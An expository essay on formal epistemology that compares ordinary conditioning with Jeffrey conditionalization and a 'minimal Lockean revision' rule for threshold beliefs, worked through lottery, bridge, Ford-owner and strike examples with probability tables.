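# Revising threshold beliefs with the smallest change: Jeffrey conditionalization compared with ordinary conditionalization

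## What are threshold beliefs, and why can conditioning remove them?

Belief revision is the study of how a rational agent should change her beliefs when she receives new information. It became a separate subject in the mid-1980s, when researchers combined computer scientists' work on updating databases with philosophers' work on how theories change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) covers this history. Theorists describe belief in two ways. It can be all or nothing, so that an agent either believes it will rain or does not, or it can be a degree of confidence in each proposition, measured by a number between 0 and 1. Much of formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies belief with mathematical tools, concerns how the two descriptions are related.

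On one simple view, an agent believes whatever she finds probable enough. When such an agent accepts new information, she can follow the textbook rule and condition on it, which makes her certain of it. Or she can use a more general rule, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, to raise its probability only as far as belief requires. Her choice affects which of her other beliefs she keeps.

### Degrees of belief and the threshold

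The model starts with a finite set of possible worlds. Each world is one way things might be that settles every question the agent is considering. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so "it rains" is the set of rainy worlds. The conjunction of two propositions is the overlap of their sets, and the negation of a proposition is the set of all worlds outside it. One proposition follows from another if it is true in every world where the other is.

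The agent's probability function P gives each world a number, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability of a proposition φ is the sum over the worlds where φ is true, so P(φ) measures her confidence in φ. Assume that every world has positive probability. The agent then rules out no world in advance, and only logical truths, which hold in all worlds, have probability 1.

The Lockean thesis says that it is rational to believe a proposition exactly when it is rational to be confident enough of it. Richard Foley named the thesis in the early 1990s after John Locke, because he found the idea suggested in Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. If λ is the threshold for belief, an agent believes φ exactly when P(φ) ≥ λ, where P(φ) is the probability the agent gives φ. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) call the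 set of all propositions that reach λ a Lockean belief set.

The threshold λ has to be above 1/2. The probabilities of φ and not-φ add up to 1, so if λ were exactly 1/2, an agent who thinks a coin is fair would believe both that it will land heads and that it will not. With any higher λ, she can never believe both. Setting λ = 1 would make belief the same as certainty, and an agent who gives every world some positive probability is certain only of logical truths. A few philosophers still defend λ = 1, including Isaac Levi, according to Shear and Fitelson's *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (2018). The thesis doesn't fix a value between 1/2 and 1, and many philosophers let the threshold vary with the context. The examples below use 0.8 to keep the arithmetic easy.

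### Five lottery tickets

Threshold beliefs can be jointly inconsistent, which is a well-known defect, or at least an oddity. In a lottery with five tickets, exactly one winner and equal chances, ticket 1 loses with probability 4/5. If λ is 0.8, the agent therefore believes that ticket 1 loses, and she believes the same of each of the other four. But the proposition that tickets 1 and 2 both lose has probability 3/5, so she does not believe it. Each further ticket lowers the probability by another 1/5, until the proposition that all five lose has probability 0. Since she is certain that some ticket wins, her beliefs cannot all be true.

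With a higher threshold, the example only needs more tickets. If there are n tickets, each one loses with probability 1 − 1/n, which reaches 0.99 at a hundred tickets. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, is a larger version of this case. David Makinson's preface paradox has the same structure. An author believes every statement in her book, but also believes that the book contains a mistake, because books usually do.

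The problem arises only when beliefs are combined. Any consequence of φ is true in all the φ-worlds and perhaps in others, so it is at least as probable as φ, and an agent who believes φ also believes the consequence. As Flaminio and colleagues point out, a Lockean belief set is therefore deductively closed (it contains everything that follows from its beliefs taken together) if it contains every conjunction of its beliefs.

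Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *On Probabilistic Representation of Nonprobabilistic Belief Revision*, counted this against threshold beliefs. They granted that some philosophers might welcome gaps in an agent's beliefs, since real people do not see everything that follows from what they think. But they replied that threshold beliefs do not have enough gaps to reflect that limitation, because the agent still believes every consequence of each single belief, however remote. They advised continuing to treat belief as probability 1 and leaving some propositions without any probability. A defender of the threshold can answer that the lottery agent is right to believe each proposition without believing their conjunction, because each one is a good bet and the conjunction is a bad one.

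### The bridge

In other cases threshold beliefs are perfectly well behaved. Let φ be "the bridge opens on time" and ψ "a delivery was missed", and keep λ at 0.8. The two propositions divide the possibilities into four worlds, to which the agent gives these probabilities:

| | ψ: a delivery was missed | not-ψ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ: the bridge opens on time | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| not-φ | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
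| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Four worlds make sixteen propositions, and only four of these have a probability of at least 0.8. They are φ (0.87), "φ or not-ψ" (0.89), "φ or ψ" (0.98), and the logical truth, which holds in all four worlds. The last three follow from φ. So the agent believes exactly φ and what follows from it, and her beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence. She has no belief either way about the delivery.

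Any threshold λ above 0.61 and up to 0.87 would give her the same beliefs, since the most probable proposition she does not believe, that φ and ψ are not both true, has probability 0.61. Flaminio and colleagues prove that with finitely many worlds, every threshold lies in an interval of thresholds that give the same beliefs.

### Conditioning on the missed delivery

Now the agent learns that a delivery was missed. The usual rule for taking this in is conditionalization, or conditioning for short, and it relies on conditional probability:

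P(φ|ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ), where P(ψ) must be above 0.

P(φ|ψ) is the share of ψ's probability that lies in worlds where φ is also true. An agent who conditions on ψ takes P(φ|ψ) as her new probability for φ, and does the same for every other proposition. She sets the probability of each world where ψ is false to 0 and divides the probability of each remaining world by P(ψ), which brings the total back to 1. *Can Information Theory Help Us Remove Outdated Beliefs?* (Olsson, 1995) gives an example with three worlds of probability 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. An agent who learns that the actual world is one of the first two changes these probabilities to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The first world remains twice as probable as the second.

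In the bridge example P(ψ) is 0.5, so the agent doubles the two ψ-worlds, to 0.78 and 0.22, and strikes out the other two. Her probability for φ is now 0.39/0.50 = 0.78. That is below the threshold, and she stops believing that the bridge opens on time. She does not come to believe that it opens late, since not-φ has only 0.22; she suspends judgement. Her beliefs change as follows:

| Proposition | Before | After | The agent |
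|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.87 | 0.78 | drops it |
| φ or not-ψ | 0.89 | 0.78 | drops it |
| φ or ψ | 0.98 | 1 | keeps it |
| ψ | 0.50 | 1 | adds it |
| ψ or not-φ | 0.52 | 1 | adds it |

Apart from logical truths, that is the whole of it. She started with φ and its consequences and ends with ψ and its consequences.

The loss is striking because ψ does not contradict φ. Even among the worlds with a missed delivery, the one where the bridge opens on time is more than three times as probable as the one where it does not. What undoes the belief is where its probability came from. P(φ) is an average of two conditional probabilities, weighted by how probable ψ and not-ψ are:

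P(φ) = P(ψ) · P(φ|ψ) + P(not-ψ) · P(φ|not-ψ) = 0.5 · 0.78 + 0.5 · 0.96 = 0.87.

The agent's probability for an on-time opening was above the threshold because opening on time was nearly certain in the worlds where all deliveries arrived. Conditioning on ψ gives those worlds a weight of 0, which lowers the probability to 0.78. Conditioning can remove any threshold belief whose probability ψ lowers, even slightly, if that probability started close enough to the threshold. In this example, the agent loses the belief for every λ above 0.78 and up to 0.87.

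Before the news, she believed "φ or not-ψ", which in classical logic amounts to "if a delivery was missed, the bridge opens on time". This conditional and ψ together entail φ. But she believed the conditional largely because she thought there was an even chance that no delivery was missed, which would make it true. Once she rules that out, the conditional's probability falls from 0.89 to 0.78, and she no longer believes the premise she needed to infer φ.

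An agent who believes only what she is certain of never loses a belief by conditioning. (Here I assume that some worlds may have probability 0, so that she can be certain of more than logical truths.) If P(φ) = 1, the worlds where φ is false have probability 0. Dividing by P(ψ) leaves them at 0, so P(φ|ψ) = 1. Lindström and Rabinowicz call this property Preservation. A threshold belief in φ, by contrast, allows not-φ a probability of up to 1 − λ, and conditioning can raise that probability enough to remove the belief. In the example, not-φ started with probability 0.13, most of it in a ψ-world, and conditioning on ψ nearly doubled that probability.

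### Conditioning on something she already believes

An agent can lose beliefs even by conditioning on something she already believes. In the five-ticket example, she believes that ticket 1 loses. Once she conditions on this, each of the other four tickets loses with probability 3/4, so she gives up her beliefs that they lose.

Shear and Fitelson calculated how far conditioning on one belief can lower the probability of another. If φ and ψ both have probability at least λ, then P(φ|ψ) is at least (2λ − 1)/λ. This is because not-φ has probability at most 1 − λ, and even if all of that lies inside ψ, dividing by P(ψ) raises it to no more than (1 − λ)/λ. For λ = 0.8 the bound is 0.75, so the five-ticket lottery is the worst case at that threshold. For the agent to switch from believing φ to believing not-φ, the probability of φ would have to fall to 1 − λ or lower. The bound excludes this whenever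 λ² + λ is greater than 1, which holds for λ above about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. Below that value, learning something she already believed could cause such a switch, which gives some reason to set the threshold higher.

An agent can lose her belief in φ by learning ψ, which she already believed, only if her beliefs are not closed under conjunction. P(φ|ψ) is never smaller than P(φ and ψ), so an agent who believed the conjunction would still believe φ after learning ψ. The bridge agent's beliefs were closed, but she lost φ because she learned something she had not believed.

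Shear and Fitelson think the lottery agent is not necessarily making a mistake. She believed that ticket 1 would lose but was not certain, so becoming certain gives her new information. With that ticket ruled out, each of the others is more likely to win.

### More than belief requires

The agent needs a probability of only 0.8 to believe ψ, but conditioning raises it to 1. Some theorists object that this is more certainty than belief requires, and that the agent may have to give up other beliefs to get it. They appeal to minimal change, the idea that someone who takes in new information should change her existing beliefs as little as possible to accommodate it. On this view, an agent gives up a belief "only when forced to do so", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and nothing in the bridge example logically forces her to give up φ.

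Flaminio and colleagues concede that the principle is informal and turn it into two requirements on threshold beliefs. If the agent already believes ψ, her beliefs should not change. If she does not, the probability of ψ should rise only to λ. Conditioning violates the first requirement in the lottery, where it removes four of her beliefs, and the second in the bridge example, where it raises the probability of ψ from 0.5 to 1.

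Olsson repeats a respectable argument of David Lewis's that conditioning is itself a minimal change, because it is the only way to make a proposition certain while preserving the ratios among the probabilities of the surviving worlds. This argument assumes that the agent should become certain, which the critics dispute. If she has checked the delivery records and cannot seriously doubt them, her probability for an opening on time is now 0.78, and if she still believed φ, she would believe something that falls below her own threshold for belief. If she has only a remark from a colleague who is sometimes wrong, it is hard to defend assigning ψ a probability of 1, or giving up φ on that basis.

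The proposal to stop at the threshold has several precursors. Gärdenfors's *The dynamics of belief* (1986) gives postulates for revising and withdrawing beliefs when a probability function represents the agent's state of mind. Gärdenfors also co-developed the AGM theory, the standard logical account of belief revision. Flaminio and colleagues cite him for the method of revising threshold beliefs by conditioning, but as Lindström and Rabinowicz describe his theory, its beliefs are propositions with probability 1, which conditioning cannot remove. Shear and Fitelson later studied in detail what happens when an agent follows Foley's thesis and conditions, and compared the outcome with AGM.

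Cantwell and Rott instead argued that Jeffrey's rule suits the Lockean thesis better than conditioning does, since an agent who can believe a proposition without being certain of it should also be able to learn it without becoming certain. Flaminio and colleagues, who name both pairs of authors among their inspirations, also adopt Jeffrey's rule. The rule leaves only the new probability of ψ open, and they set it at λ, the lowest value at which the agent believes ψ.

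## How does raising information only to the threshold work?

Jeffrey designed his rule for experiences that make a proposition more probable without making it certain. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener knows that the reader on a Shakespeare record is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and gives each a probability of about 0.5. When the record plays, she is fairly sure she recognises Gielgud's voice, and her probability that he is the reader rises to about 0.9.

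To get there by conditioning, she would need to have become certain of a proposition that captures what she heard. "The reader is Gielgud" doesn't qualify, because she is not certain of it. A full description of the sound might, but she cannot produce one, and Jeffrey doubts that she would recognise it if someone else wrote it out for her. He accepts that definite features of the sound gave her a good reason to change her mind, but she can have had that reason without being able to put it into words. He thinks most everyday recognition is like this, whether of a friend's handwriting or of a familiar food. In *Decision* he describes how he and his wife gradually became sure that the man greeting them on Broadway was Mayor Dinkins. They had plenty of clues, including police, cameramen and campaign badges, but no list of sensory certainties to condition on.

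Diaconis and Zabell (1983), in *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule*, add a second difficulty. Conditioning requires the agent's earlier probability for the evidence, but she may not have had one if she had never thought about that evidence before, even when she can now state it exactly.

### Jeffrey's rule and rigidity

Suppose that experience moves the probability of ψ from P(ψ) to some new value α, and let Q be the agent's new probability function. Like any probability function, Q makes the probability of φ a weighted average:

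Q(φ) = Q(ψ) · Q(φ|ψ) + Q(not-ψ) · Q(φ|not-ψ).

The weights are now α and 1 − α. The two conditional probabilities are still open, and Jeffrey fills them in with a condition he calls rigidity: for every proposition φ, the agent's probability for φ given ψ is the same after the change as before it, and so is her probability for φ given not-ψ. Putting the old values into the equation gives Jeffrey conditionalization:

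Q(φ) = α · P(φ|ψ) + (1 − α) · P(φ|not-ψ).

P(ψ) must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for both conditional probabilities to be defined. The formula also implies rigidity. It gives "φ and ψ" probability α · P(φ|ψ), and dividing this by α, the new probability of ψ, gives P(φ|ψ) again. The same argument works for not-ψ. An agent therefore follows the formula if and only if her change of mind is rigid.

Jeffrey illustrates this with the hypothesis that the reader on the record loved Vivien Leigh. The listener thinks this very likely if the reader is Olivier (say 0.9) and unlikely if he is Gielgud (say 0.2), and the sound of the voice changes neither judgement. Before the record plays, the hypothesis has probability 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.55. Afterwards it has probability 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.27. The probability falls only because she has changed her mind about who is reading.

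If α = 1, the second term of the formula vanishes and Q(φ) = P(φ|ψ), which is ordinary conditioning. If α = P(ψ), then Q(φ) = P(φ), so the prior is unchanged.

The word "rigidity" comes from mechanics. Engineers often start by treating the rods and gears of a mechanism as perfectly stiff, and account for bending and vibration later if they need to. Jeffrey likewise expected his condition to hold only within limits. Diaconis and Zabell show how easily it could fail in the example of the record. The quality of the recording might reveal its date, which could bear on other questions even after the listener has settled who is reading.

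Ordinary conditioning needs rigidity just as much as Jeffrey's rule does. In *Probability*, Jeffrey imagines drawing a jelly bean from a bag in which half of the green beans are lime and half are mint. You see for certain that yours is green, but you also see its shade, and you know that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade. Your probability for mint should be 2/3, although your old probability for mint given green was 1/2. If you had only received the word "green" by telegram, 1/2 would have been right. Jeffrey proves that conditioning on a proposition is equivalent to becoming certain of it while keeping all probabilities given that proposition fixed, and his own rule removes only the requirement of certainty.

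Sometimes there is a positive argument for rigidity. Diaconis and Zabell consider three coming trials of a surgical procedure, which have eight possible outcomes. The agent thinks the order of the results is irrelevant, so that a single success is equally likely to come first, second or third. A colleague then tells her that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times with 80 successes. This should change her probabilities for how many of the three will succeed, but it gives her no information about their order. Her probabilities for the possible orders, given any particular number of successes, therefore stay the same. The rule works the same way here, except that it averages over four cases (zero, one, two or three successes) instead of two (ψ and not-ψ).

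Jeffrey points out that if each possible world is its own case, rigidity holds trivially, since a proposition is simply true or false in any one world. Any reassignment of probabilities to the four worlds of the bridge example would then fit his formula. Jeffrey's rule therefore guides an agent only if she can use a coarser division. For a revision by ψ, this means assuming that the news affects her other beliefs only by changing her belief in ψ. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that this assumption can fail when a change in one belief gives the agent reason to change her conditional beliefs too. He concludes that both kinds of conditioning are tools of judgement rather than valid rules of inference.

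### Setting the new probability at the threshold

In Jeffrey's examples, experience determines α. When the listener hears the voice, her probability becomes about 0.9. Flaminio and colleagues instead use the threshold λ to set α. They require that nothing change if P(ψ) ≥ λ, and that the new probability of ψ be exactly λ otherwise.

They meet both requirements with a new probability function R, which they define world by world:

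R(w) = P(w) · max{1, λ/P(ψ)} for each world w where ψ is true,

R(w) = P(w) · min{1, (1 − λ)/P(not-ψ)} for each world w where ψ is false.

If the agent does not yet believe ψ, then P(ψ) is below λ, so the ratio λ/P(ψ) is above 1 and the maximum equals this ratio. P(not-ψ) is above 1 − λ, so the ratio (1 − λ)/P(not-ψ) is below 1 and the minimum equals that ratio. Revision therefore multiplies the probability of every ψ-world by λ/P(ψ) and that of every other world by (1 − λ)/P(not-ψ). The ψ-worlds' total probability rises from P(ψ) to λ, and the other worlds' total falls from P(not-ψ) to 1 − λ. These totals sum to 1, so R is a probability function, and ψ is exactly at the threshold.

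R is then also Jeffrey's rule with α = λ. To find R(φ), add up the φ-worlds on each side:

R(φ) = P(φ and ψ) · λ/P(ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ) · (1 − λ)/P(not-ψ) = λ · P(φ|ψ) + (1 − λ) · P(φ|not-ψ).

Rigidity is visible in the definition, because multiplying all the ψ-worlds by the same number leaves the ratios between them alone.

If P(ψ) is above λ, both factors are 1 and R is P. Jeffrey's rule with α = λ would instead lower the probability of ψ to λ, which is why Flaminio and colleagues call their method closely related to his rule but not equal to it. Suppose someone tells the bridge agent that the bridge will open on time, and she already gives this a probability of 0.87. Jeffrey's rule with α = 0.8 would lower it to 0.8, so hearing the proposition affirmed would make her doubt it more. The maximum and minimum in the definition prevent this. When P(ψ) = λ, the two rules agree because both leave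 P unchanged.

The definition requires that ψ be true in at least one world, since otherwise P(ψ) would be 0. The definition also works when ψ is a logical truth. In that case ψ is false in no world, so the second line never applies, and she already believes ψ.

The agent's new beliefs are all the propositions φ with R(φ) ≥ λ. Flaminio and colleagues call this change of beliefs minimal Lockean revision. They show that R is the smallest change in one sense of distance between probability functions.

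An agent's old beliefs are not enough to predict her new ones, because the revision works on her probabilities. A second agent, also with a threshold of 0.8, gives the worlds "φ and ψ", "φ and not-ψ", "ψ and not-φ" and "neither" the probabilities 0.30, 0.53, 0.15 and 0.02. Like the first agent, she believes φ, at 0.83, and what follows from φ, and nothing else. If she revises by ψ, her probability for φ falls to about 0.73 and she gives it up, whereas the first agent still believes φ after revising by ψ, as the calculation below shows.

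### The bridge under the new rule

In the bridge example, ψ is the proposition that a delivery was missed. P(ψ) is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, so the agent has to raise P(ψ) to 0.8. The factor is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the ψ-worlds and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the others.

| World | Prior | Factor | R | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | 0.39 | 1.6 | 0.624 | 0.78 |
| ψ and not-φ | 0.11 | 1.6 | 0.176 | 0.22 |
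| φ and not-ψ | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.192 | 0 |
| neither | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0 |

The two ψ-worlds now have a total probability of 0.624 + 0.176 = 0.8, so she believes that a delivery was missed. The two φ-worlds have a total probability of 0.624 + 0.192 = 0.816, so she still believes that the bridge opens on time. Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer directly: 0.8 · 0.78 + 0.2 · 0.96 = 0.816.

Her conditional probabilities are still 0.78 and 0.96. Conditioning gave the worlds without a missed delivery a weight of 0, but R gives them 0.2, which is enough to keep φ just above the threshold.

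Her other beliefs come out as follows:

| Proposition | Prior | R | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.87 | 0.816 | 0.78 |
| φ or not-ψ | 0.89 | 0.824 | 0.78 |
| φ or ψ | 0.98 | 0.992 | 1 |
| ψ | 0.50 | 0.8 | 1 |
| ψ or not-φ | 0.52 | 0.808 | 1 |
| φ and ψ | 0.39 | 0.624 | 0.78 |

With R she believes the first five of these. She has kept everything she believed before and added ψ and its consequence "ψ or not-φ". She believes that a delivery was missed and that the bridge opens on time, but the last row shows that she gives a probability of only 0.624 to both being true, so her beliefs no longer contain all their own conjunctions.

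She has also ruled out no world that was possible for her, because R multiplies every world's probability by a positive number as long as λ is below 1. Conditioning would give the worlds without a missed delivery probability 0, and no later multiplication could raise that probability. In *Minimal and Credibility-Limited Iterated Revision of Deductively Closed Lockean Belief Sets*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues say that an agent can apply their rule again when more information comes in because the rule keeps possible worlds possible.

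### Part of the way to conditioning

In every row of the last table, R lies 60 per cent of the way from the prior to the conditioned value. For φ, conditioning lowers the probability from 0.87 to 0.78, a drop of 0.09, and R is 0.054 below the prior. For ψ, conditioning raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, a rise of 0.5, and R is 0.3 above the prior.

This holds in general. If P(ψ) is below λ, then for every proposition φ

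R(φ) = (1 − t) · P(φ) + t · P(φ|ψ), where t = (λ − P(ψ))/(1 − P(ψ)).

The number t is the rise ψ needs to reach the threshold, divided by the rise it needs to reach certainty. In the example, t = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The identity follows from the definition of R, and it is enough to check it for single worlds, since the probability of a proposition is the sum over its worlds. First note that 1 − t = (1 − λ)/(1 − P(ψ)), which is (1 − λ)/P(not-ψ). In a world w where ψ is false, conditioning gives 0, so the right-hand side is just (1 − t) · P(w). That is P(w) multiplied by (1 − λ)/P(not-ψ), exactly as in the definition. In a world w where ψ is true, conditioning gives P(w)/P(ψ), so the right-hand side is P(w) multiplied by

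1 − t + t/P(ψ) = 1 + t · (1 − P(ψ))/P(ψ) = 1 + (λ − P(ψ))/P(ψ) = λ/P(ψ),

which is the other factor in the definition.

An agent who revises this way therefore moves from her prior towards the result of conditioning on ψ, and stops at the first point where she believes ψ. Jeffrey's rule with other values of α gives the other points on the same straight path, from the prior at α = P(ψ) to full conditioning at α = 1. R changes the probability of a proposition in the same direction as conditioning on ψ would, and both leave it unchanged if the proposition is independent of ψ.

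The more improbable ψ was, the closer her revision comes to conditioning. With λ at 0.8, she covers a third of the distance if P(ψ) was 0.7, and about 78 per cent of it if P(ψ) was 0.1. As P(ψ) approaches 0, t approaches λ but never reaches it. If she already believes ψ, the formula for t gives zero or a negative number. A negative t would move her away from the conditioned state, so under the rule she stays where she is.

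The identity also suggests when R would be the right response to a colleague's remark that a delivery was missed. Suppose that, after hearing him, the agent gives probability 0.6 to his having checked the records. If he has checked, she learns only that a delivery was missed, and otherwise she learns nothing from his remark. Her new probabilities should then be 0.6 times the conditioned ones plus 0.4 times the old ones, which is R. But minimal Lockean revision derives the 0.6 from her threshold and her prior for ψ, however reliable the colleague is, so her evidence may not support that number.

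## Which old beliefs does each rule keep?

Minimal Lockean revision moves the agent part of the way from her prior to the credences she would have after conditioning on ψ, so we can compare the two rules belief by belief. Which old beliefs each rule keeps depends on whether she already believed ψ.

### When she did not believe ψ

If P(ψ) is below λ, R(φ) equals (1 − t) · P(φ) + t · P(φ|ψ), where t is the fraction of the distance from P(φ) to P(φ|ψ) that the agent moves. Since t is strictly between 0 and 1, R(φ) always lies between P(φ) and P(φ|ψ).

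Suppose φ is an old belief that survives conditioning. Then P(φ) and P(φ|ψ) are both at least λ. R(φ) is an average of the two, so it is also at least λ, and the agent still believes φ under R. Now suppose she did not believe φ before but does under R. Then P(φ) is below λ and R(φ) is at least λ, so P(φ|ψ) must be at least λ, and she would also have come to believe φ by conditioning.

Minimal Lockean revision therefore keeps every old belief that conditioning keeps, and adds only beliefs that conditioning also adds. In the bridge example, the two rules add the same beliefs, but only conditioning drops any old ones.

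A similar argument covers Jeffrey's rule with a new probability α above λ. As α rises, Q(φ) moves steadily towards P(φ|ψ). If the agent has stopped believing φ at α = λ, a higher α lowers Q(φ) further, and if she has started believing φ, a higher α raises it further. So every change in her beliefs at α = λ also occurs at any higher α, which may bring other changes too. In the bridge example, Q(φ) = 0.96 − 0.18α, so she keeps believing that the bridge opens on time until α passes about 0.89. She keeps "φ or not-ψ" until α passes about 0.91.

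### Which beliefs can be saved?

The comparison does not say how many beliefs an agent saves by stopping at the threshold. She believes φ after minimal Lockean revision exactly when λ · P(φ|ψ) + (1 − λ) · P(φ|not-ψ) is at least λ. Rearranging gives

P(not-φ|ψ) ≤ ((1 − λ)/λ) · P(φ|not-ψ).

When λ is 0.8, the factor on the right is 1/4. For the bridge agent, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.96/4 = 0.24, so she narrowly keeps φ. For the second agent, with probabilities 0.30, 0.53, 0.15 and 0.02, the left side is about 0.33 and the right side is again about 0.24, so she loses φ.

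Since P(φ|not-ψ) is at most 1, the belief can survive only if P(not-φ|ψ) is at most (1 − λ)/λ, which means that P(φ|ψ) is at least (2λ − 1)/λ. Minimal Lockean revision can therefore save a belief from conditioning only if P(φ|ψ) lies in the gap between this number and λ:

| Threshold λ | Lowest probability of φ given ψ at which R can keep φ | Width of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
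| 0.7 | 0.571 | 0.129 |
| 0.8 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.889 | 0.011 |
| 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.003 |

The width of the gap is (1 − λ)²/λ, which shrinks quickly as λ rises. At a threshold of 0.95, the only extra beliefs the new rule saves are those that conditioning would have left within about 0.003 of the threshold, so the rule helps less than the bridge example might suggest. At low thresholds it saves many more, but some of them look odd. With λ at 0.6, an agent can end up believing both φ and ψ even though she gives φ a probability of only 0.35 given ψ.

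Genin (2019), in *Full & Partial Belief*, gives an example that falls exactly on the edge of the gap. An agent considers who in an office owns a Ford, and gives probability 0.6 to Alice, 0.3 to Bob and 0.1 to nobody. If her threshold is above 0.75 and at most 0.9, her only belief apart from logical truths is that Alice or Bob owns the Ford. She then learns that Alice does not. Conditioning raises the probability that Bob owns it to 0.75 and the probability that nobody does to 0.25, so she stops believing that Alice or Bob owns it.

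The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, which uses the same example, counts this as good news for anyone who thinks that information can undercut a belief by taking away its support without supporting its negation. Most of the probability of "Alice or Bob" came from Alice. Under minimal Lockean revision, the probability that nobody owns the Ford goes from 0.1 to 0.1 · λ/0.4, so the probability of "Alice or Bob" becomes 1 − λ/4. This is at least λ only if λ is at most 0.8. For thresholds above 0.75 and up to 0.8, minimal revision therefore keeps a belief that conditioning would undercut. For higher thresholds, both rules remove it.

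### What does she fail to learn?

The price of changing less is that she draws fewer conclusions from what she accepts. Let χ be "the site manager phones the supplier today". Suppose the agent gives χ a probability of 0.9 if a delivery was missed and 0.1 if none was, and gives ψ a probability of 0.5 as before. Her prior for χ is then 0.5. If she conditions on ψ, her probability for χ becomes 0.9 and she believes it. Under minimal Lockean revision it becomes

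0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74,

and she does not. She would have to raise ψ to 0.875 before she believed that the manager will phone.

The probability of the conditional "if a delivery was missed, the manager phones", understood as "not-ψ or χ", falls from 0.95 to 0.92 in the revision, so the agent still believes it. She now also believes that a delivery was missed, but she does not believe that the manager will phone, even though this follows from her other two beliefs. In the original bridge example, by contrast, the agent who conditioned on ψ could not infer φ because she lost the conditional.

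Conditioning never adds a belief that she could not have reached by such an inference. P(χ|ψ) is at most P(not-ψ or χ), because

1 − P(χ|ψ) = P(ψ and not-χ)/P(ψ) ≥ P(ψ and not-χ) = 1 − P(not-ψ or χ).

So if she comes to believe χ by conditioning on ψ, she already believed "if ψ, then χ". Shear and Fitelson prove this in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, and they report that Konstantin Genin extended the result to Jeffrey conditionalization. The result also holds for minimal Lockean revision because, as the comparison above shows, that rule adds no beliefs that conditioning doesn't also add. If she stops at the threshold, she therefore misses only some of the conclusions that follow from ψ and what she already believed.

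However, she can miss quite a lot of new conclusions. The same inequality determines whether φ survives and whether she comes to believe χ. With λ at 0.8 and P(χ|not-ψ) at 0.1, she comes to believe χ only if P(χ|ψ) is at least 0.975. Saved beliefs have a probability given ψ between 0.75 and 0.8, whereas the conclusions she fails to draw can have any probability given ψ from 0.8 up to almost 1. How many propositions fall into each range depends on her prior, so there is no fixed ratio of beliefs saved to conclusions missed. But if χ is the sort of thing she wanted to learn by asking about deliveries, keeping φ may not make up for missing χ.

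One can defend the figure of 0.74. An agent who gives a probability of 0.2 to no delivery having been missed should take into account that the manager would then probably not phone. If 0.8 is the right probability for ψ and her conditional probabilities have not changed, then 0.74 is the right probability for χ.

### Can she come to believe the opposite?

An agent who gives up a belief usually suspends judgement, but she can also reverse the belief by coming to believe its negation. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) distinguishes these two changes. One principle it discusses is that an agent who does not believe not-p and then discovers p should not reverse any of her beliefs.

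Conditioning can violate this principle at any threshold. Keep λ at 0.8, let φ again be "the bridge opens on time", and let ψ now be "the steelworkers are on strike". The agent's probabilities are:

| World | Prior | After conditioning | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.076 |
| ψ and not-φ | 0.19 | 0.905 | 0.724 |
| φ and not-ψ | 0.78 | 0 | 0.197 |
| neither | 0.01 | 0 | 0.003 |

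She starts out believing φ, which has probability exactly 0.8, and has no belief about the strike, since not-ψ has probability 0.79. After conditioning on ψ she gives not-φ a probability of about 0.905, so she believes that the bridge will not open on time. Under R the probability of not-φ is about 0.726, so she loses her belief in φ without coming to believe not-φ.

This holds for minimal Lockean revision in general. If she believes φ, then not-φ has a probability of at most 1 − λ. No world's probability grows by more than the factor λ/P(ψ), so

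R(not-φ) ≤ (1 − λ) · λ/P(ψ).

If she did not believe not-ψ, then P(ψ) is above 1 − λ and the right side is below λ, so she cannot come to believe not-φ. If she did believe not-ψ, she can reverse at least that belief, since the revision makes her believe ψ.

It is doubtful whether this counts in favour of the rule. In the strike example, her probability for an on-time opening drops to about 0.27, so she is fairly confident that the bridge will open late but does not believe that it will. If she has read the union's announcement, she should believe that the bridge will open late.

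### When she already believed ψ

If P(ψ) is at least λ, then R is P, and minimal Lockean revision changes none of her beliefs. Conditioning may still remove some. The five-ticket lottery showed this, but the same thing can happen with two ordinary beliefs about the bridge. Let ψ be "a delivery was missed" again, keep λ at 0.8, and suppose the agent's probabilities are these:

| | ψ: a delivery was missed | not-ψ | Total |
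|---|---|---|---|
| φ: the bridge opens on time | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| not-φ | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

She believes that the bridge opens on time (φ) and that a delivery was missed (ψ), each with probability exactly 0.8. Each belief is evidence against the other, so if she conditions on ψ, her probability for φ falls to 0.61/0.80, or about 0.76, and she gives φ up. She also gives up "φ or not-ψ", which falls from 0.81 to the same value. The table is symmetric, so if she conditioned on φ, she would lose ψ instead.

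She violates Weak Preservation, the principle that an agent who already believes ψ should not lose any belief when she revises by ψ. This principle is weaker than AGM's Preservation postulate, which protects old beliefs against any new information consistent with them. Genin discusses essentially the same principle under the name Cautious Monotony and says it is widely accepted as a minimum requirement among theorists of non-monotonic reasoning, in which new premises can defeat earlier conclusions.

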